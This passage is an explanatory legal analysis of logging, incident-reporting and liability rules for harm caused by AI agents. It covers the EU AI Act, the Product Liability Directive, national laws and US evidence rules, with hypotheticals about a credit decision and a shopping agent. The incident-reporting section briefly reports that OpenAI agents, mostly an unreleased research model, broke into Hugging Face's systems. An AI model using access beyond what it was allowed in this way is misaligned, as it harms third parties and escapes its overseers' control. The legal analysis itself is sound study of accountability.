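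Two other parts of the draft are more useful to an investigator. The draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a skipped check could be worth logging. And if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so the €360 charge for bolts would not count.

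### A credit decision by three agents

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026, give some guidance on classifying agents but not on logging. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, they treat several agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A firm therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting a credit decision into small steps. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

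Suppose a person who earns €3,200 a month applies to a bank for a loan in 2028. The bank's agent passes her bank statements to a document agent from a second firm. That agent sends her income directly to a scoring agent from a third firm, which returns a low score, and the bank's agent refuses the loan. The bank later learns that the score was based on an income of €2,300. Either the document agent or the scoring agent may have swapped the digits.

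The bank combined the agents and put the result into service for its own use. The draft guidelines do not settle how to divide the logging duties, but this is the most likely division:

| Firm | Role | Logs it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Provider and deployer of the combined system | The combined system's logs under the bank's control, with its financial records |
| Scoring firm | Provider of its own high-risk system, if it sells the agent for assessing people's credit | Its agent's logs under its control, for at least six months |
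| Document firm | Neither provider nor deployer of a high-risk system, if it sells a general document reader | None under Articles 19 and 26 |

If the scoring firm had sold the bank all three agents as one product under its own name, it would be the provider of the whole system and the bank would be only the deployer. The companies that supply the agents' language models have separate duties and do not become providers of the credit system just by supplying a model.

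All three firms could follow the retention rules and still have no copy of the message with the applicant's income, which would show which agent made the mistake. The bank never received the message, so it is not under the bank's control. The document firm has no duty to keep logs. The scoring firm must keep the logs its agent generates, but the Act does not expressly require those logs to contain the text of incoming messages. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the wider problem that when several agents make a decision, no single log records the whole decision.

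An authority could reply that a credit system lacks the traceability Article 12 requires if its records don't show what income it used. That argument is strong against the bank, which designed the combination and could have sent the message through its own gateway. Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But it doesn't list messages between agents, so the bank still needs to ask for them. The simplest solution is a contract in which both suppliers agree to keep these messages for a set period and hand them over on request.

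Treating the three agents as one system may also narrow the monitoring that Article 72 requires. The article requires an analysis of a system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but Mahale reads this as excluding components within one system. On that reading, the analysis does not have to cover the exchange between the document agent and the scoring agent.

If the applicant asks, Article 86 requires the bank to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bank might have to tell her that it refused the loan because of a low score, and perhaps that the score was based on a figure of €2,300. Mahale argues that Article 86 does not require the bank to find out which component produced the wrong figure.

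Even if all the messages survived, the firms would still have to agree on what counts as the cause. Mahale simulated a decision in which a search step retrieves a value and a later tool call usually acts on it. When the cause was defined as the last step that still affected the outcome, it was the tool call in all 60 runs, but when it was defined as the step whose own action made the largest difference, it was the search in 52. Both answers are defensible, as with the two definitions of a decisive step, and Mahale notes that the records the Act requires would not show which rule a provider had used.

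### The interaction-trace gap

Some failures begin with a person who trusted an agent too much or did not know that a check was their job. A 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that ordinary logs miss such failures. It considers logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors insufficient for complying with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes a minimum record with six parts, which for the refused loan might contain the following:

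| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The bank's agent passes the case to a loan officer |
| Declared and observed role | The bank calls the agent an adviser, but the officer accepts all its recommendations |
| Oversight checkpoints | The officer has to review the file before the bank refuses the loan |
| Repair episodes | The applicant disputes her income and someone corrects it |
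| Grounding signals | The bank statement behind the income figure |
| Owner of the final decision | The officer who is answerable for the refusal |

Recording the checkpoints and who owned the decision would especially help attribution under the point-of-no-return definition, which depends on who had to catch a mistake.

The legal claim is weaker, because Article 12 mentions none of these six parts. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty, and says Article 14, on human oversight, is a better legal basis for richer records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties. A bank could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show that its loan officer had a real chance to intervene.

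Article 12 concerns events that a system can record automatically. Software can record that an officer opened a file for four seconds, but someone has to judge whether the agent was in practice an adviser or the decision-maker. A detailed record of how employees check an agent's work could also be used to monitor the employees.

The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about a fare. These examples show what the record might contain, but not whether it would help investigators find more causes. *Moffatt* is also a doubtful example because the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an ordinary log of outputs would have preserved the same evidence.

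### Incidents with general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It classes the most capable of these models as having systemic risk, meaning their failures could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, their providers must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

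The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that match those in the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

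For the Hugging Face intrusion, the five-day limit would probably have run from July 20, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. But it is unclear whether the duty applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duty begins only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI had never released the internal research model that carried out most of the intrusion.

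The text of the Act largely supports this reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, which is explanatory and not binding, exempts models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The argument that breaking into another company's systems does affect people's rights is a weak basis for a reporting duty, because a limit on a recital's exemption does not by itself place an unreleased model under Article 55.

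A better argument relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 percent of the agents. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market and it counted as having systemic risk, OpenAI may have had to report the intrusion because of Sol's part in it. On The Next Web's reading, a company that used only unreleased models could cause the same damage without having to report it under Article 55.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces showing what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Even where Article 55 applies, the provider reports to the AI Office and does not have to publish its traces or give them to the company its agents attacked.

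## What missing records mean in liability claims and under other laws

A person harmed by an AI agent rarely has access to its logs. If she sues, she normally has to prove what caused the harm, so she loses if nobody can show what went wrong. To ease this burden, the law can let courts order the defendant to hand over its records, presume a fact until the defendant disproves it, or hold each of several companies liable for the whole loss without proof of which one caused it. The EU's new product liability rules include all three measures.

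### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, which a correction in May 2026 changed from December 9. It may also cover an older agent if its maker changes it substantially.

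Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely for work, or loss of data not used for work. The bolt-buying firm therefore can't use it to recover its overcharge, because it is a company and lost only money. Consumers who lose only money can't use it either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Contract law and other national rules may still help in such cases.

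The directive's main rules on evidence are in Articles 9 and 10:

| Provision | What the court does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(1) | Orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal | The claimant has shown that her claim is plausible |
| Article 10(2)(a) | Presumes a defect | The defendant fails to disclose that evidence |
| Article 10(2)(b) | Presumes a defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
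| Article 10(2)(c) | Presumes a defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm |
| Article 10(3) | Presumes that the defect caused the harm | The defect is established and typically causes such harm |
| Article 10(4) | Presumes a defect, its causal role or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present its evidence in an understandable form, so a maker might have to turn thousands of spans into a readable timeline.

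Recital 46, in the directive's explanatory text, applies the safety-rule presumption to a product that lacks a legally required means of logging. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, this could cover a high-risk AI system that cannot record events. The recital is less clear about a system that can log but whose maker deleted the records.

### A claim without the tool results

Suppose Anna subscribes to a shopping agent that its maker launched in January 2027. She asks it to order bolts for a garden swing, each able to hold 150 kilograms. The agent reads a shop's page through a web tool, tells her that the bolts are rated for 150 kilograms and orders them. One bolt snaps, and Anna falls and breaks her wrist. The bolts turn out to be stamped "50 kg". The maker kept the agent's messages and a list of its tool calls, but not what the tools returned.

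| Possible cause | What the missing tool result would show | What it would mean for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread or invented the rating | A rating of 50 kg, or none | The agent is probably defective |
| The shop's page was wrong | A rating of 150 kg | The agent is probably not defective |
| The shop sent the wrong bolts | A rating of 150 kg | The agent's order probably did not cause the injury |

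Anna must prove her injury, a defect in the agent and a causal link between them. Her medical records prove the injury. The defect is harder to prove because, under the directive, it depends on whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, not on how well it worked. An agent that orders bolts in the wrong colour isn't defective, but one that orders bolts too weak to hold a person might be. The maker could still argue that nobody should rely on a shopping agent for engineering advice.

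Anna shows the court her request, the agent's answer and the broken bolt, which should make her claim plausible. The court orders disclosure, and the maker hands over the messages and the list of calls, but not the tool results, which it never saved. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so on the most natural reading the maker has not failed to disclose anything, and the court can't presume a defect on that ground. If the maker had saved the results and refused to produce them, the presumption would apply.

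The answer is less certain if the maker saved the results but deleted them after Anna complained. The directive imposes no general duty to preserve evidence, and it leaves sanctions for disobeying a disclosure order largely to national law.

Anna's best option is probably Article 10(4). She has to persuade the court that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely, but she doesn't have to explain how the agent works. The directive mentions technical complexity as a particular source of difficulty, not the only one, so she can argue that missing records count too. The maker could reply that a lost web page is an ordinary gap in the evidence. To show that a defect is likely, she might find an archived copy of the page from the week before, listing 50 kilograms. The shop could have changed the page in between, so the copy would not be conclusive, but she only needs to show a likelihood.

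If the court accepts that the agent was defective, it can presume that the defect caused the fall, because a fall is a typical result of ordering bolts that are too weak.

The maker can rebut this if the shop's records show that the page listed 150 kilograms that day or that the shop packed the wrong bolts. It could also argue that Anna fitted the bolts badly, since an injured person's own fault can reduce or remove her compensation. But if the agent was defective and the shop was careless, the shop's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes Anna. The maker also remains liable if the defect came from a later software update under its control.

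Anna does not need to know which part of the agent failed. The maker is liable for defective components it built into its product, including another company's language model. If the model was defective, its developer may also be liable, and Anna can claim the full amount from either company. To recover money from the developer, the maker then has to work out which component failed. The directive thus moves part of the attribution problem from the injured person to the companies, which are better placed to solve it. This does not help Anna if the shop alone was at fault, because the shop's own systems are not part of the maker's product.

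### Whether makers gain by logging less

A maker has to disclose damaging records it kept, but no presumption automatically arises against it for records it never made. This seems to reward keeping fewer records, although a maker that has no record of the tool result also loses what may be its best defence.

Suppose the tool results would clear the maker in a share $q$ of plausible claims and defeat it in the rest. If claimants win a share $p$ of such claims when the results are missing, then, ignoring storage costs, saving them pays when

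$$1-q < p$$

If claimants win 40 percent of cases without the results, a maker whose results would clear it in 80 percent of cases would lose only 20 percent by saving them. A maker whose results would clear it in only half of cases would lose 50 percent by saving them. The rule therefore encourages makers of reliable agents to log more, but makers of unreliable agents, whose records matter most to injured people, may gain by logging less.

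According to the Bundestag's report on a hearing in the German parliament, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner expects the threat of disclosure to encourage defendants to deter hopeless claims by showing evidence before a lawsuit begins. That is plausible for a maker whose records clear it. For other makers, a duty to keep specific records would be more effective than the fear of a presumption against them.

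### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, in which the claimant has to show that someone breached a duty of care. It left the types of compensable loss to national law, so it could have covered lost money where national law allowed this. On evidence, it would have added:

- disclosure before a lawsuit, if a company had refused a request for evidence about a high-risk AI system
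- court orders to preserve such evidence
- a presumption that a defendant who disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence had breached the duty in question
- a presumption, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output

The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The proposal also gave providers of high-risk systems a reason to keep good logs, because the court was not to presume a link between the fault and the output if the claimant could reasonably use the logs to prove it.

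These rules would have done little for Anna, because the orders covered only high-risk systems and a shopping agent is unlikely to be one. A preservation order also can't recover records that nobody saved. The rules might have helped the loan applicant whose income either of two agents could have misreported. She could have asked a court to order the companies to keep the message containing her income before they deleted it.

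The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official on October 6, 2025.

The dispute has since returned to the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Her reply misses part of the problem, because the AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets authorities punish them but doesn't set rules for compensating the people they harm.

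### National versions

EU countries had to put the Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany and Italy followed in the autumn. Spain was at an early stage in late October (Legal 500, *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

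The German law goes further than the directive by also letting courts order evidence from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In Anna's case, that could include the shop or whoever runs the web tool. Third parties can refuse to reveal their trade secrets. If one refuses without a valid reason, the court can impose penalties, but it can't presume that the agent was defective, because that presumption applies only to the defendant.

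Italy has also passed a separate law on AI, which took effect on September 30, 2026. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* says the law is partly meant to fill the gap left by the withdrawn EU proposal. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that courts can order either side or a third party to produce system logs, in contract and other claims. If a party refuses without good reason to produce certain documents connected with the AI Act, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. For other evidence, it may draw its own conclusions from the refusal. If the breach of an AI Act duty led to the harm, the court presumes the causal link.

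Italy's law covers damage from the use of any AI system, so a firm harmed by a wrong order might be able to use the law to get its supplier's logs, if the supplier kept any.

### Lost evidence in the United States

US courts expect a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what happens if electronic evidence is lost because that party did not take reasonable steps to keep it. The rule applies only if nobody can restore or replace the evidence. The court's response then depends on the harm and the motive:

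| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Take measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party |

Suppose Anna lives in the United States, and the maker saves tool results but deletes them after 30 days. If she first complains on day 40, the maker has probably done nothing wrong under this rule. If she threatens to sue on day 10 and the maker still lets the page be deleted, the court can act, unless the shop can supply the same page. But the court can presume that the lost page showed 50 kilograms only if it finds that the maker intended to keep the page from her, and not if the maker was just careless.

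The EU presumption does not require a bad motive, so it is easier for a claimant to use in that respect. But neither rule penalizes a company simply for never recording its tool results, unless another law required it to record them.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

On May 13, 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that the logs could show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and that people who used it to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

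OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The company normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order affected most ChatGPT users and many customers whose software called OpenAI's models directly, but not business customers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the general duty, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on October 9. OpenAI could resume deleting new chats as of September 26, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

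The privacy objection was strong, because the court required OpenAI to keep private conversations in bulk when only a small share could have mattered. The publishers' concern was also reasonable, since nobody can check whether a deleted chat was relevant. Taking a sample early might have met much of the publishers' need with less harm to privacy. A sample would not work for a claim like Anna's, which depends on the record of one order.

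The court order also covered only outputs. These may be enough to show that ChatGPT copied an article, but they rarely show why an agent placed a wrong order.

### Incident reports, audits and vehicle recorders

US states have begun to require reports from developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Rules for cars more often require data to be recorded.

| Rule | What it produces | Could someone find a cause from it? |
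|---|---|---|
| California's frontier-AI law | A short report on a critical safety incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar report | No |
| Audits under Illinois's frontier-AI law | An outside check on the developer | Only if the developer kept records of the failed run |
| US crash reporting order for automated vehicles | A report on each qualifying crash | Rarely, without the vehicle's data |
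| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | Often for the vehicle's movements, seldom for a software decision |
| Data storage system for automated driving | Times when the system or the driver took over | Yes for who was driving, no for why the system erred |

California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours. A regulator could use these reports to spot a pattern or decide whom to question, but the reports don't have to include traces or tool results. Both laws also target far more serious events than Anna's fall.

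An audit could reveal that a developer never saves tool results, and the developer might then start saving them before the next failure. But an auditor who arrives months after a failure can't recover records the developer didn't keep.

Car makers face more specific rules. US law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder, but it specifies what a recorder must save if a car has one. This includes the car's speed and whether the driver braked during the five seconds before a crash. A 2024 rule extends that period to 20 seconds for future cars. These data can show that a car did not brake, but not whether its software failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and miscalculated the distance.

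For automated driving, the most useful question is often whether the person or the system was in control. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, requires a separate recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. German law also requires the car to record its position and the time when control changes. These data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

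These recorders work because lawmakers first chose a dispute to settle and then required the few fields that would settle it. A similar rule for shopping agents could require the maker to save each order, the tool result behind it and any approval from the customer. In Anna's case, those records would show whether the agent had misread the page. The maker would also have to keep them long enough to cover a later claim, because under the Product Liability Directive an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.
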